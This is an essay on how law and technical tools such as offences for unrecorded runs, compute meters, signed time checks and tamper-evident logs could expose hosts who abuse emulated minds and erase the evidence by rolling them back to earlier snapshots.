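In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, Ienca and Andorno warn that criminals might one day use the host's tactic on humans. With neurotechnology, meaning devices that read or alter brain activity, they could erase victims' memories to avoid being identified, or simply to hurt them. The paper proposes four rights, two of which bear on erasure.

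The right to mental integrity would protect people against an act that directly manipulates their neural signals, lacks their informed consent, and results in physical or psychological harm. A rollback meets the first two conditions if an emulation's states count as neural signals. The third is harder to meet, because the rollback leaves the restored worker in perfect health. The harm came from the abuse, and the host would say the rollback cured it.

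Ienca and Andorno's right to psychological continuity can be violated without harm, unlike their right to mental integrity, but it fits memory edits and long rollbacks better than this case. It protects a person's habitual thoughts, preferences and choices from changes that others make without consent, and the 09:00 snapshot contained all the worker's habits. A host could even claim that restoring it protected the worker's character from the effects of trauma. In *The Negative Dimension*, Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen (2025) apply Parfit's threshold, under which a person ceases to exist only after losing more than about half of the psychological connections that normally hold from one day to the next. Losing ten hours comes nowhere near that. They suggest that smaller losses may instead raise an issue of mental integrity, but a violation of that right requires harm, at least as Ienca and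 Andorno define it.

In *Minding rights*, a later paper with a larger group of scholars, Ienca and Andorno left open whether an interference must be harmful to violate mental integrity (Ligthart, Ienca and colleagues, 2023). The group worries that without some limit the right would forbid ordinary persuasion. Loading an earlier copy of somebody's mind is easy to distinguish from persuasion, so a law on emulations could drop the harm test without that risk. Ligthart and colleagues also point out that stimulating a brain from outside the skull can interfere severely with a mind while hardly affecting the body, which is a good reason not to rely on bodily offences alone.

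These are human rights, which mainly bind governments, but a prosecutor would need a crime. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right*, credit Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel with the seminal proposal for a right against severe interference with the mind by the state or anybody else. Douglas has since defended such a right in a book, partly by arguing that people own themselves and therefore their minds. A host would dispute that premise, because it owns the computer and may hold a contract for the file. Istace, in *Protecting the mental realm*, recommends finding out what human rights law already protects before adding to it.

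The legal scholar Adam Kolber gives a similar reason against a new offence. He told Gizmodo, in *Why we need memory altering drugs*, that existing law already prohibits many of the worst uses of memory drugs, including their use on one's victims. That is true for humans, because erasing a person's memory requires drugging or injuring them, which is already a crime. But a host can erase an emulated mind's memories by loading a file on its own machine. Unless the law separately forbids loading the file, the erasure may not be a crime.

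A legislature could instead treat erasure as a reason to lengthen the sentence for abuse. This would avoid punishing a host twice for one plan. But the longer sentence would apply only after a conviction for abuse, which the erasure is meant to prevent. Erasure also harms the victim in a way the abuse does not, because the restored worker cannot complain or refuse to work for the host again, and goes on trusting someone it has good reason to fear.

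The offence is harder to define without criminalising honest hosts, who would restore backups after crashes. If prosecutors had to prove that a host meant to hide a crime, nearly every host would say the erasure was maintenance. A better definition might cover any act that removes a stretch of experience from every surviving copy, unless the emulation validly consented or the host recorded a permitted reason at the time. Intent to conceal abuse would make the offence more serious. Because the definition refers to surviving copies, it would also cover a host that abuses a spur and deletes it while the original keeps working undisturbed.

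### The biopsy patient

A real American surgical case shows how hard the exceptions would be to write. In Time (2007), the surgeon Scott Haig described a patient he calls Ellen, who was having a biopsy of a lump on her collarbone. She was afraid of losing consciousness and insisted on a local anaesthetic, though she accepted "some sedation" if the doctors thought it necessary. The pathologist, who could not hear the room, announced over the intercom that she had a very bad cancer. She began to scream, and the anaesthetist at once injected propofol, a sedative that put her to sleep and left her with no memory of the previous few minutes, probably by preventing their storage in long-term memory. She woke ten minutes later, cheerful and unaware that she had slept. Haig told her that they would have to wait for the final results. She died about six years later, and he never told her what had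 happened.

Kolber (2008), in *Freedom of Memory, Part 2*, argues that the injection probably went beyond what Ellen had agreed to, since she was presumably thinking of pain and not of bad news, so the doctors might have been liable for negligence or battery. The law excuses treatment without consent in an emergency, but it is doubtful that this was one unless she was thrashing about dangerously. Kolber also notes that the anaesthetist had erased some of the evidence against himself. He still thinks a charge of obstructing justice would be unlikely to succeed, because it is hard to name any proceeding that the injection obstructed. If a prosecutor did find a suitable charge, the anaesthetist could plead that he chose the lesser of two evils, since the injection that destroyed the evidence also relieved her distress.

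Opinion on the case is still divided. MJA InSight+ (2014) reports that Glannon, who defended blocking memories of surgery, thinks the injection was justified, but also asks what would follow if the patient had overheard an insult or suffered a criminal assault. Haig wrote in 2007 that he was still not sure it was right, and that the nurses had looked at him accusingly. He sounded more confident in *Off Our Meds* (2014), where he told The Last Word on Nothing that there was no point in causing unnecessary psychic pain when the patient would soon get the news anyway.

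Under the erasure offence proposed above, the anaesthetist would need a recorded reason, and sparing a patient a few minutes of terror might be an acceptable one. The six years of silence that followed are much harder to excuse. Ellen was going to learn of the cancer in any case, so telling her about the injection later would have done her little harm and would have let her complain. A host that restores an emulation after an accident should likewise have to tell it, within a fixed time, that some of its experience is missing and why. This rule would place almost no burden on an honest host, but to hide the abuse, an abusive host would have to lie in a statement that others could check.

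### Destroying evidence that nobody is looking for

*Therapeutic Forgetting* (Kolber, 2006) examines whether existing laws against destroying evidence cover memory. The main American statute on obstructing justice has a catch-all clause for schemes it does not list. Long before memory drugs, courts held that getting a witness drunk to keep him from testifying was obstruction. Kolber argues by analogy that a rapist who drugged his victim so that she could not testify at his trial might also be guilty of obstruction.

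In that example the trial is already coming. But at 09:06 nobody has complained about the host and nobody is investigating it, so there is no proceeding to obstruct. A host that is better at erasing abuse is also less likely to expect a proceeding. The Supreme Court made a related point in 2005, when it overturned the conviction of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that shredded papers about the energy company Enron. The jury had been free to convict without finding that the firm had any particular proceeding in mind. A host with a policy of deleting old branches every night would also argue that it had no particular proceeding in mind.

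After Enron collapsed, Congress passed a broader law, which the U.S. Government Publishing Office (2011) lists as *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*. It carries up to twenty years in prison and covers acts done in "contemplation" of a federal matter. The law firm McGuireWoods cites a 2012 appeal decision, *United States v. Powell*, for the view that the matter need not have begun. Of existing laws, this one is probably the closest to what a prosecutor of emulation abuse would need. However, the matter must fall within the jurisdiction of a federal agency, and no agency is responsible for emulations. The prosecutor must also prove intent to impede. The law protects only records, documents and tangible objects. In 2015 the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a fisherman who had dumped undersized fish, limiting "tangible objects"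 to things that people use to record or preserve information. A stored snapshot would probably qualify. A running emulation would be an awkward case, particularly if the law regarded it as a person and therefore as a witness.

The Central Intelligence Agency's interrogation tapes show how such a case can fail even when no one disputes the destruction. In 2002 the agency filmed interrogations of two terrorism suspects at a secret prison in Thailand. Michigan Public's *No Charges In Destruction Of CIA Interrogation Tapes* (2010) reports that there were 92 tapes, a few of which showed harsh methods. In November 2005 Jose Rodriguez, the head of the agency's clandestine service, had them destroyed. According to *No Criminal Charges Sought Over C.I.A. Tapes* (Mazzetti and Savage, 2010), internal agency emails recorded his argument that destroying the tapes would cause far less trouble than letting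 the public see them. The agency had concealed the tapes from the federal courts and from the September 11 commission, which had asked for records of the interrogations. A lawsuit seeking images of interrogations was already under way when the tapes were destroyed.

A special prosecutor, John Durham, investigated for nearly three years, and in November 2010 the Department of Justice announced that he would bring no charges for the destruction. Officials gave no detailed reasons. Michigan Public's sources cited insufficient evidence, and Mazzetti and Savage mention as one obstacle Rodriguez's claim that two of the agency's lawyers had approved his order. It is hard to prove that somebody corruptly destroyed evidence if lawyers told them they could. A corporate host could arrange the same protection in advance by having its lawyers approve a deletion policy.

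There was also no simple rule requiring the agency to keep its interrogation tapes. Rush Holt, a congressman from New Jersey, tried to add one to an intelligence bill, but other legislators blocked it. Under such a rule, a prosecutor would have had to prove that the agency made the tapes and deliberately failed to keep them, but not what Rodriguez thought a court might do with them.

### Running an emulation without a record

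The record offence would apply that lesson to hosts by making it a crime to run an emulation, or restore one from a snapshot, without entering the required record in a log that the host could not secretly change. The entry might give the time, the snapshot, the speed and length of the run, and the reason for ending it. It need not contain the emulation's thoughts, which the emulation may want to keep private. The host in the 09:00 example would then have to either record a six-minute run that it would struggle to explain or commit a crime by leaving it out.

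Many existing laws punish a missing record. Lorry drivers in Britain and the European Union have to use a tachograph, a device that records their driving hours, and driving without one is an offence even if the driver is wide awake. The law exists because tired drivers kill people and because, without a record, nobody can tell after a journey how long the driver was at the wheel. Similar reasons apply to computers that run emulated minds, since abuse can do serious harm and is hard to detect once the victim's memory has been erased.

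Many people will still find it unfair to convict a host that hasn't been shown to have hurt anyone, and it would be unfair if courts used the offence as a roundabout way to convict hosts of abuse. The conviction should be for operating a mind in secret, which deprives the emulation of its only protection whether or not the host misuses the opportunity. For many regulatory offences, Canadian courts require the prosecutor to prove only the act, then acquit a defendant who took all reasonable care. That rule would suit a host whose logging failed because of a faulty disk or an employee's mistake, despite proper precautions.

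The penalty for missing records is harder to settle. If the maximum were a small fine, an abusive host would pay it to avoid a conviction for torture. Drink-driving law has the same problem, and in Britain a driver who refuses a breath test without a reasonable excuse risks much the same punishment as one who fails it. Copying that approach would mean long prison sentences for missing records, which nobody should receive for carelessness. The sensible compromise is probably a fine for careless failures and a serious sentence for a host that knowingly ran an emulation off the record. The prosecutor would have to prove that the host knew, but not what happened during the run.

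A host might also object that the law forces it to write down evidence against itself. Ienca and Andorno describe how the European Court of Human Rights separates material that exists independently of a suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant, from answers a suspect must give. The boundary is unclear, because in *Funke v. France* the court objected when the authorities tried to make a man hand over his own bank statements. The safest arrangement would be to send each entry to an outside body as the emulation runs, before anybody is a suspect, so that investigators would never have to demand it from the host.

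### Choosing to forget

Some emulations would want to forget an accident or abuse by a former host, and an erasure offence that ignored their wishes would be cruel. Liao and Sandberg (2008), in *The normativity of memory modification*, think people should be free to make that choice, provided that they do not harm others or, in certain ways, themselves, and have no duty to keep the particular memory. Kolber defends a similar freedom but observes that a memory has value to other people. A victim who keeps a painful memory bears the whole burden, while everybody benefits if it helps to convict a dangerous person. Victims who decide for themselves may therefore forget more than is good for society.

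Kolber describes a robbery victim who takes a powerful drug to dull the memory, knowing that it will weaken the case against the robber. Some American courts have convicted people of obstruction for consequences they knew about but did not want, so in theory the victim could be guilty. Kolber thinks a prosecution is unlikely. The erasure offence should rule one out by exempting any emulation that asks to lose its own memories.

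Kolber's *The limited right to alter memory* (2014) gives the example of a patient who wakes during surgery and realises that members of the surgical team are assaulting her. Erasing the memory could spare her years of distress but also destroy the only chance of a conviction. Doctors might record her account first, but the treatment may have to start too soon for that, and courts often refuse to hear statements made outside court.

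Emulations could largely escape this dilemma. The host, or better an independent body, could save a sealed snapshot of the victim before the rollback, so that the restored emulation forgets while the evidence survives. The snapshot would contain a mind in distress, however, and somebody would have to make sure nobody ran it. Emulations would also not have to decide in a hurry. Much of the human debate concerns propranolol, a blood-pressure drug that seems to work best within six hours of a trauma, when nobody can tell who will suffer lasting effects. Critics doubt that a person in shock can decide well whether to take it, while Kolber replies that doctors accept a shocked patient's consent to an amputation. An emulation could be paused until an adviser was ready to talk to it, without experiencing the wait.

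A victim may also not need to lose the whole memory of the abuse. Farahany, in *The Costs of Changing Our Minds*, considers using propranolol to blunt the fear attached to the memory of a recent rape. An edit that removed an emulation's terror but left its memory of the facts intact would leave it able to testify. But such an edit would be much harder than a rollback, and a defence lawyer would say the editor had tampered with the testimony.

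Hosts would find advance consent the most useful kind. An emulated worker might sign a contract at 08:00 allowing the host to roll it back whenever necessary. Such a clause should never excuse abuse, because agreeing to lose an hour is not agreeing to whatever happens in it. Whether it should excuse the erasure depends on whether the worker at 08:00 can decide for the branch that lives through the hour and then ends. The blogger Brad, in *Squicky memory erasure story with propofol*, writes that he held conversations under the sedative Versed and remembers nothing of them. He thinks of the man who held them as a "fork" of himself who might have felt doomed to a sort of death had he known. Brad had presumably agreed to the sedative, but the fork would be the one to disappear.

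In 2011 the Supreme Court of Canada held in *R. v. J.A.* that nobody can consent beforehand to sexual activity that takes place while they are unconscious, because consent requires a mind able to withdraw it. By the same reasoning, a branch should be able to refuse its own erasure whatever the 08:00 worker signed. But this would let any spur that changed its mind demand to keep running at the host's expense, and it might make short-lived copies impossible to use. The host could reasonably reply that the worker knew the bargain and that both sides relied on it.

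A workable rule might accept advance consent for short, ordinary runs of a kind the emulation has already experienced and remembers. The branch could still object, and the host would then have to save its final state and report the matter, but would not have to keep the branch running. Nobody should be able to consent in advance to losing evidence of a crime. When a branch asks for the rollback, the restored emulation will not remember asking, so an outside body must hold the request. Otherwise, the host could invent one.

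### When the time limit should start

Most American federal crimes have a five-year time limit, which normally runs from the date of the offence. In the tapes case, concealment used up part of that time. The agency destroyed the tapes in November 2005, and Mazzetti and Savage note that the public first heard of it in December 2007, more than two years later. Durham made his decision as the limit expired. The lost time may not have changed the outcome, since he still had nearly three years, but a host that erased its victim's memory could expect the whole period to pass before anyone suspected anything.

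Time limits encourage victims to act promptly and protect defendants from old accusations after witnesses have forgotten and papers have gone. The first reason does not apply to victims who have no memory of the crime. Protecting defendants matters more, because an innocent host might also lose the records and staff that could clear it. The duty to keep a log would help such a host, and a guilty host has no good claim to benefit from destroying evidence.

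Under American law, if a DNA test identifies a suspect in a federal felony after the time limit for prosecution has passed, prosecutors get a new period of the same length, starting from the match. The discovery of an abandoned snapshot from the middle of an erased interval could restart the limit in the same way. The UK's Animal Welfare Act is more cautious. It gives prosecutors six months from the date when they have enough evidence, but never more than three years from the offence. A three-year maximum would be too short for emulations, since a snapshot might sit undiscovered on a disk for decades.

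The time limit for prosecution should start when an investigator, or an emulation able to complain, first has good reason to suspect the crime. If it started on the day of the offence, a host could commit the abuse, restore the snapshot, and leave the worker switched off until it was too late to prosecute. The limit should run in calendar time because the time an emulation experiences depends on how its host runs it. Five calendar years would be 500 years to a worker running at 100 times human speed, and no time at all to one that was switched off.

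## Noticing abuse that no victim remembers

A time limit that starts when someone first suspects the crime does not help if nobody ever suspects it. The best evidence of how much goes unnoticed when victims cannot remember comes from surgery, where doctors can test whether patients are aware during an operation and question them afterwards.

### What surgical patients do not report

The isolated forearm technique, which dates from the 1970s, tests whether a patient is awake under anaesthesia. Anaesthetists often give a drug that paralyses the muscles, so a patient who wakes up cannot move or speak. Before giving it, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one upper arm to keep the drug out of the forearm, so the hand can still move. Someone then tells the patient to squeeze their hand, and to squeeze twice if in pain.

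Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues used the technique on 338 patients aged 18 to 40, shortly after a doctor had put a breathing tube into the windpipe (*Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*, 2022). Thirty-seven (11%) responded. Nearly half of those 37 signalled pain, according to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022). None of the patients remembered the commands, though one clearly recalled the surgery. In an earlier study, *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), researchers tested 260 adults at six sites. Twelve (4.6%) responded, and five of them signalled pain. None of the 253 patients questioned later remembered anything from the operation.

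Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018), in *Isolated forearm technique*, pooled 22 studies and found a much higher rate, with 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8%) responding at some point. But they rated most of the studies low in quality, and many patients had received light anaesthesia, so the figure is probably too high for ordinary surgery.

Surveys that rely on memory give far lower figures. The *5th National Audit Project (NAP5) on accidental awareness during general anaesthesia* (2014) counted cases that patients in the United Kingdom and Ireland reported themselves. It estimated one case for every 19,600 anaesthetics, and one in 8,200 among patients who had received a paralysing drug. The overall estimate was based on about 2.77 million anaesthetics, according to *Preventive strategies for reducing intraoperative awareness* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025).

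Researchers find more cases of awareness under anaesthesia when they question every patient. The usual method is the Brice interview, which asks for the last thing the patient remembers before going to sleep, the first thing after waking, and anything in between. The Royal College of Anaesthetists' *NAP5 summary of main findings and incidences* gives a rate of one or two per 1,000 from such interviews. The newest large trial, reported in *Total Intravenous vs Volatile Inhalational Anesthesia for Major Noncardiac Surgery* (Jhanji, Booth and colleagues, 2026), found a similar rate. It used a version of the interview 3 and 30 days after surgery on patients aged 50 or over in 49 British hospitals, and found two certain or probable cases among about 2,500 patients.

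In a recent North American trial, none of the 19,768 heart-surgery patients reported being aware during the operation. Guo, Cheng and Yi (2026), in *Reassessing pharmacologic amnesia*, calculate that earlier rates for heart surgery would have predicted 80 to 300 cases. They do not find the lack of reports reassuring, because the trial did not interview patients and counted only what they chose to mention.

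The gap between testing and remembering depends on which figures one compares. The 4.6% in the 2017 study is about 900 times the audit's rate, and the 11% among young adults is more than 2,000 times. Everyone who takes the forearm test has had a paralysing drug, so it is fairer to compare only the audit's paralysed patients, which reduces the ratios to about 380 and 900. The 2017 figure is only 23 to 46 times the rate in the interview studies. In one small study that Linassi and colleagues included, 37 of 56 patients responded and nine remembered something, a ratio of about four to one. Forgetting therefore doesn't explain all of the largest gap, because interviews alone find 20 to 40 times as many cases as the audit did.

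The meaning of a squeeze is also uncertain. Lennertz and colleagues spoke both commands and nonsense to their patients, and while 13 patients responded only to the command, four responded only to the nonsense. Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, points out that patients in these studies squeeze when told to but hardly ever use the free hand to call for help, and show no anxiety later. He suspects that being partly paralysed rouses the brain. Some of the missed cases may therefore involve much less than full wakefulness, although a patient who signals pain deserves to be believed.

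None of these ratios applies to emulations. They depend partly on how imperfectly anaesthetic drugs block memory, whereas a rollback removes the memory completely. The number of victims who later remember would be zero whether a host had abused its workers once or ten thousand times, so multiplying that number by 900 would not show how much abuse had occurred. Awareness during surgery is also an accident that staff try to prevent, while an abusive host chooses when to act and tries to hide the abuse.

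The forearm test's method is more useful here than its numbers. It works because patients can respond during the operation, using a hand that the drug cannot paralyse. Even in surgery the test is a research tool, and *Making brain monitoring routine* notes that nobody uses it routinely. An emulation would need a similar way to answer questions, one that its host cannot block.

### What a rollback may leave behind

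If the restored worker in the 09:00 example can see an accurate clock, it will notice that six minutes have gone.

Messages are better evidence because their recipients keep them. At 100 times human speed, a worker that sent one message per hour of its own time would send ten in those six minutes and later remember none of them. Even messages that don't mention the abuse can be evidence. If the worker was about to send a colleague a report when the host saved the snapshot, it may send the same report twice, once before the host restores the snapshot and once after.

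An emulated colleague in the same simulated office might have seen the worker in distress, or might only remember a conversation that the worker has forgotten. If the host copied the worker during the run, the copy would remember everything up to that point.

The computer may also hold evidence the abuser missed, such as an automatic backup or an error report. Some abusers keep records on purpose. In the Pelicot case in France, police found a husband's recordings of the rapes of his drugged wife only after arresting him for something else.

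### Counting the hours

Running an emulated mind uses computing, even if the host later deletes the files. Suppose an independent meter measures the computing used for a worker in hours of running at normal speed. Over one day, the host runs the worker at normal speed except between 09:00 and 09:06, when it runs the worker at 100 times normal speed and then erases the memory. The worker remembers the other 23.9 hours. The six minutes use as much computing as ten normal hours, so the meter shows 33.9 hours, ten more than the worker remembers.

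The clock and the meter together show how fast the hidden run was. A tenth of an hour is missing from the worker's day and ten hours of computing are unexplained, so the run was at about 100 times normal speed. At 36,000 times normal speed, the same ten hours would have taken one second. Hardly anyone would notice a missing second, but the meter would still show ten extra hours.

The meter would also catch a host that left the worker alone and abused a secret copy. The worker would remember all 24 hours and its clock would be right, but the meter would show 34 hours.

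The meter has to measure each emulation separately, because in a data centre with a thousand workers the ten hours would be about 0.04% of the day's total, too little to notice in the electricity bill. Short episodes are harder to catch even with a separate meter. Ten subjective minutes of abuse would add 0.7% to one worker's daily total, which a meter with an error of 1% couldn't reliably detect. If the host did this every day for a year, it would add about 60 hours, which would stand out if the meter's errors were random but not if it always read 1% too high.

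The host might also exaggerate how much computing an ordinary hour takes. If it persuaded an inspector that each ordinary hour takes 1.42 units, the 33.9 units would look like an ordinary day of 23.9 hours. An independent expert would have to work out the true figure from the software, or compare the host's figure with what other hosts use to run the same kind of emulation.

There are innocent reasons for extra computing, and an investigator could check most of them:

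- **Backups.** Saving a snapshot means writing a lot of data, but it does not move the mind forward at all. If backups explain the ten hours, the storage system should show the writing, and the processors should show little of the arithmetic that updates neurons.
- **Error checking.** If the machine repeats every step to catch errors, the extra computing would appear every day, in about the same proportion, for every worker on that type of machine.
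- **A crash.** A failure might force the host to restore a backup and repeat lost work. But losing ten hours of running at normal speed would leave a gap of ten hours in the worker's day, and this gap was six minutes.
- **Tests.** Engineers who try out new software on a copy normally keep the version number and the results. If the copy was a whole human mind, though, somebody lived through the test, and an investigator would still need to know how the host treated it.
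- **Agreed short-lived copies.** The worker should remember agreeing to a spur, because it had to agree before the host made the copy. Ten hours of work should also have produced something. This is a weak check, since a host could let a spur work for an hour and abuse it for nine.

If nothing explains the ten hours, that is a good reason to send in an inspector. It does not show that abuse took place, because the meter measures only how much computing the host used, and an honest host with poor records could also have hours it cannot explain.

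### When the host controls the clock and the messages

The host runs the worker's simulated office, so it can remove most of these traces. At 09:06 it can have the office clock show 09:00, then run the whole office 1% faster than normal. The clock gains six minutes in ten hours, so it is right again by 19:06. The host can hold back every message the worker sends during the erased interval, then delete them. It can also roll back the colleagues, wipe the leftover files and, if it owns the meter, change the reading.

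The worker needs to be able to ask an outside body for the time and receive a digitally signed answer to that particular question. If it asks at what it believes is 09:01 and the answer is 09:07, it has lost six minutes. Broadcasting the signed time every minute would not be enough. The host could not forge the broadcasts, but it could deliver them six minutes late and then pass them on slightly too fast until it had caught up.

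Even this can fail, because the restored worker is identical to the snapshot. It may ask the same question it asked before the rollback, and the host can repeat the old answer. It would be safer for the outside body to start the conversation, at times the host cannot predict, and compare the worker's idea of the time with its own. It would need to call often enough to reach the worker before the host had time to correct the worker's clock.

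A regular caller can also compare memories with the worker, since the host cannot erase the caller's. If a friend or an official visitor speaks to the worker on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the worker does not remember the call, something has removed the worker's memory of part of Tuesday. The caller should ask directly about gaps, odd repetitions and lost time rather than wait for a complaint.

Hosts would need some freedom to postpone a call, for example while they repaired a machine. But at 100 times human speed, a 30-second delay is enough for 50 minutes of abuse. The law would have to set the longest permitted delay according to how fast the host can run the emulation, and treat repeated delays as a warning sign.

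Calls have two serious limits. They reach only the copy that answers, so they cannot reveal a second copy that nobody outside suspects. An investigator would need the meter for that. The host could also change the worker's answers in transit or put a different copy on the line. Long, live conversations with somebody who knows the worker well would make this harder, but preventing it would take hardware that the host cannot tamper with, such as a counter that only goes up and records every restart.

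### Insiders

At a company, somebody besides the abuser will often know that something is wrong. An engineer may have restored the snapshot, and an accountant may have had to explain the computing bill. The host cannot erase these human employees' memories by restoring an earlier copy, as it can with an emulated mind.

Insiders have exposed abuse that its victims could not report. In January 2004 Joseph Darby, an American military policeman at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, gave army investigators a disc of photographs of guards abusing prisoners. The army had promised to keep his name secret, but the defence secretary named him at a televised hearing, and hostility at home forced him to move away. An employee who exposed abuse at a host could expect similar treatment, and might also lose a career in a small industry.

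Existing whistleblower protection might not cover insiders who report the abuse of an emulation. British law protects workers who reveal information if they reasonably believe that it shows a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to somebody's health, and that revealing it is in the public interest. Abusing an emulation is not a crime at present, and a court might decide that an emulation is not "somebody". Making it an offence to run an emulation without a record would therefore help insiders as well as prosecutors, because an employee who saw an unrecorded run could report it safely without knowing what had happened to the victim.

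The European Union's 2019 directive on whistleblowers is a useful model. It lets people go to the authorities without telling their employer first, and an employer that then punishes them has to prove it had another reason. The directive covers only breaches of EU law in listed fields, but one of those is animal health and welfare, so adding emulations would not be a large change. The United States pays people who report securities fraud between 10% and 30% of the money collected when the penalties exceed $1 million. A reward might persuade a host's employees to take the risk of reporting abuse, although it might also tempt some to wait until the penalty had grown.

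The law should also let insiders copy logs for the authorities, even if the host calls them trade secrets. This permission should not cover snapshots of the victim, because an employee who took a copy home would become its host. The employee should instead tell investigators where the snapshot is so that they can seal it.

Many of a host's employees might themselves be emulations. If an emulated administrator objected to the abuse, the host could restore it from an earlier snapshot within a minute, and it would not remember objecting. Large hosts should therefore have to give full access to their systems to at least one person they cannot roll back, either a human or an emulation that runs on someone else's computer.

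A person who keeps an emulation at home has no staff who might notice abuse. If that person rents computing power, the provider might notice a customer running what looks like a human mind at 100 times normal speed. The law could require the provider to report this, as banks have to report suspicious payments. If the person owns the machine, the only outsider with any information may be the electricity supplier.

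## Keeping records that the host cannot secretly change

The host in the 09:00 example owns the computer, so it can rewrite any record the computer keeps. A tamper-evident log would limit this, because outsiders can detect whether anything in it has later been changed or removed. Cryptographers worked out how to build such logs in the early 1990s, and web browsers have depended on them for about a decade. Nobody has built one for emulations. Stopping a host from altering old entries would be fairly easy, but making sure it records everything in the first place would be much harder.

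### What the log has to record

The log needs an entry every time somebody starts, stops, copies, restores, edits or deletes an emulation. Each entry should record the time, the running speed, who ordered the change and why. Long runs also need regular entries, perhaps one for every minute the emulation experiences, so that the host cannot leave a run open and decide later how long it was.

Entries for starts, stops and changes should also include a hash of the emulation's state before and after. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and the common hash function SHA-256 produces one of 32 bytes for a file of any size. If one connection strength in an emulated brain changes, the hash of the whole brain changes completely, and nobody knows how to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. An outsider can therefore store the hash without holding a copy of the emulation.

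An honest log of the 09:00 example would look like this, leaving out the minute-by-minute entries. A and B stand for two different hashes.

| Entry | Time | Event | Hash of the worker's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | Save snapshot | A |
| 2 | 09:00 | Start at 100 times normal speed | A |
| 3 | 09:06 | Stop | B |
| 4 | 09:06 | Restore the snapshot from entry 1 | B before, A after |
| 5 | 09:06 | Start at normal speed | A |

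A reader can work out that ten hours of the worker's experience disappeared at 09:06, without learning what happened during them.

Checking that the hash at each start equals the hash at the previous stop would catch many false logs. If the host left out entry 4, the log would show a worker that stopped in state B and started again in state A, which cannot happen unless somebody replaced the state. A memory edit would cause the same kind of mismatch.

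The log is private even if it records no thoughts, because it shows when the emulation was awake and how often it asked to forget something. The host could give outsiders only a hash of each entry and let the emulation and its representative read the full entries. But times and speeds are easy to guess, and an outsider could hash guesses until one matched. Each entry should therefore include a long random number, which makes guessing impractical.

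### Chaining the entries together

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) begins with the laboratory notebook. Scientists write on numbered, sewn-in pages and leave none blank, so it is hard to add an entry later without leaving signs. A digital file can be changed without leaving any mark on the disk. The paper proposes including in each new record some information from the record before it.

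The simplest version is a hash chain. Call the entries e_1, e_2, e_3 and so on. For each entry the host computes a link:

h_i = H(h_{i-1} || e_i)

H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. To make h_3, the host appends entry 3 to the 32 bytes of h_2 and hashes the result. The chain starts from a publicly known value, h_0. Since each link depends on the one before it, the latest link depends on every entry so far.

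Suppose the host later changes entry 2 so that the worker appears to have run at normal speed, which would shrink the ten hours to six minutes. The altered entry gives a different h_2, which changes h_3, and so on through h_5. Anyone who recorded the original h_5 can recompute the chain from the altered log and see that the result doesn't match. Deleting or inserting an entry also changes the final hash.

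The chain protects nothing until an outsider has h_5. Before then, the host could alter entry 2 and recompute the links that depend on it in a fraction of a second, and the new chain would be consistent. One remedy is to publish the latest link where the host cannot alter it. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's method since 1995, and its current hash appears in the New York Times. To change an old record undetected, a forger would have to change every library's copy of the newspaper.

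The longer the host waits between publishing links, the more time it has to falsify its records. If it publishes its latest link once an hour, it has until 10:00 to decide what to write about 09:00, and at 100 times human speed that hour is more than four days of the worker's time. In a follow-up paper, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explained how to prove both the earliest and the latest time a record could have been made. A record that includes something nobody could have predicted before a certain moment must have been made after it, and a record used to cause an event that other people can see must have been made before that event.

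For emulations, this means the host should ask an outside body for a fresh random number before each run and put it in the log's opening entry, so that it cannot prepare the log in advance. When the run ends, the host should immediately send out the latest link and get a signed receipt. Haber and Stornetta suggested a similar method for telephone calls, in which each call takes linking information from the previous one and passes it on to the next.

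### Proving that one entry is there

A hash chain is awkward to check because, to show that an entry belongs to it, the host has to hand over everything that came afterwards. Crosby and Wallach calculated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that proving one event was in a chain of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data, while their own design needed three kilobytes.

The log uses a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. If the log has eight entries, the host hashes each one, joins the hashes in neighbouring pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. The host repeats the pairing and hashing to get two hashes, then one, called the root. Changing any entry changes the root.

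Suppose the worker's lawyer has a copy of entry 4 and wants to check whether it is in the log. The host supplies three hashes: one for entry 3, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8 together. The lawyer hashes entry 4, then combines that hash with the first of these, the result with the second, and that result with the third. If the final hash equals the published root, entry 4 is in the log. The host cannot make up hashes that produce the published root from a false entry, because it would have to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

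Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 entries, about two years of an emulation's life at one entry a minute, has 20 levels of pairs, so the proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. In a hash chain of the same length, the proof could take up to 34 megabytes even if the host first reduced every entry to a hash.

An outsider can use the same tree to check that the host has only added to the log. To compare yesterday's root with today's, the outsider asks the host for enough hashes to rebuild both. The host can supply them only if yesterday's entries are all still in the log in the same order. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, this takes at most 21 hashes.

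Crosby and Wallach also showed how to delete old entries by an agreed rule while proving that no others were deleted, which would let an emulation have private entries removed after some years. Their main warning is that somebody has to ask for these proofs. They assume a completely dishonest logger and at least one honest auditor. If the logger knows that nobody will check a particular entry, it can change that entry without being caught.

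### How Certificate Transparency has worked

The best evidence about such logs in practice comes from the web. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate, a signed file confirming that the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files. A careless or hacked authority might give an impostor a certificate in the bank's name, and the bank, like the restored worker, would have no way of knowing.

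*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes a system that makes authorities submit new certificates to public logs built on Merkle trees. The log returns a signed timestamp for each certificate, and website owners watch the logs for certificates they did not request. This lets them find false certificates but does not prevent authorities from issuing them.

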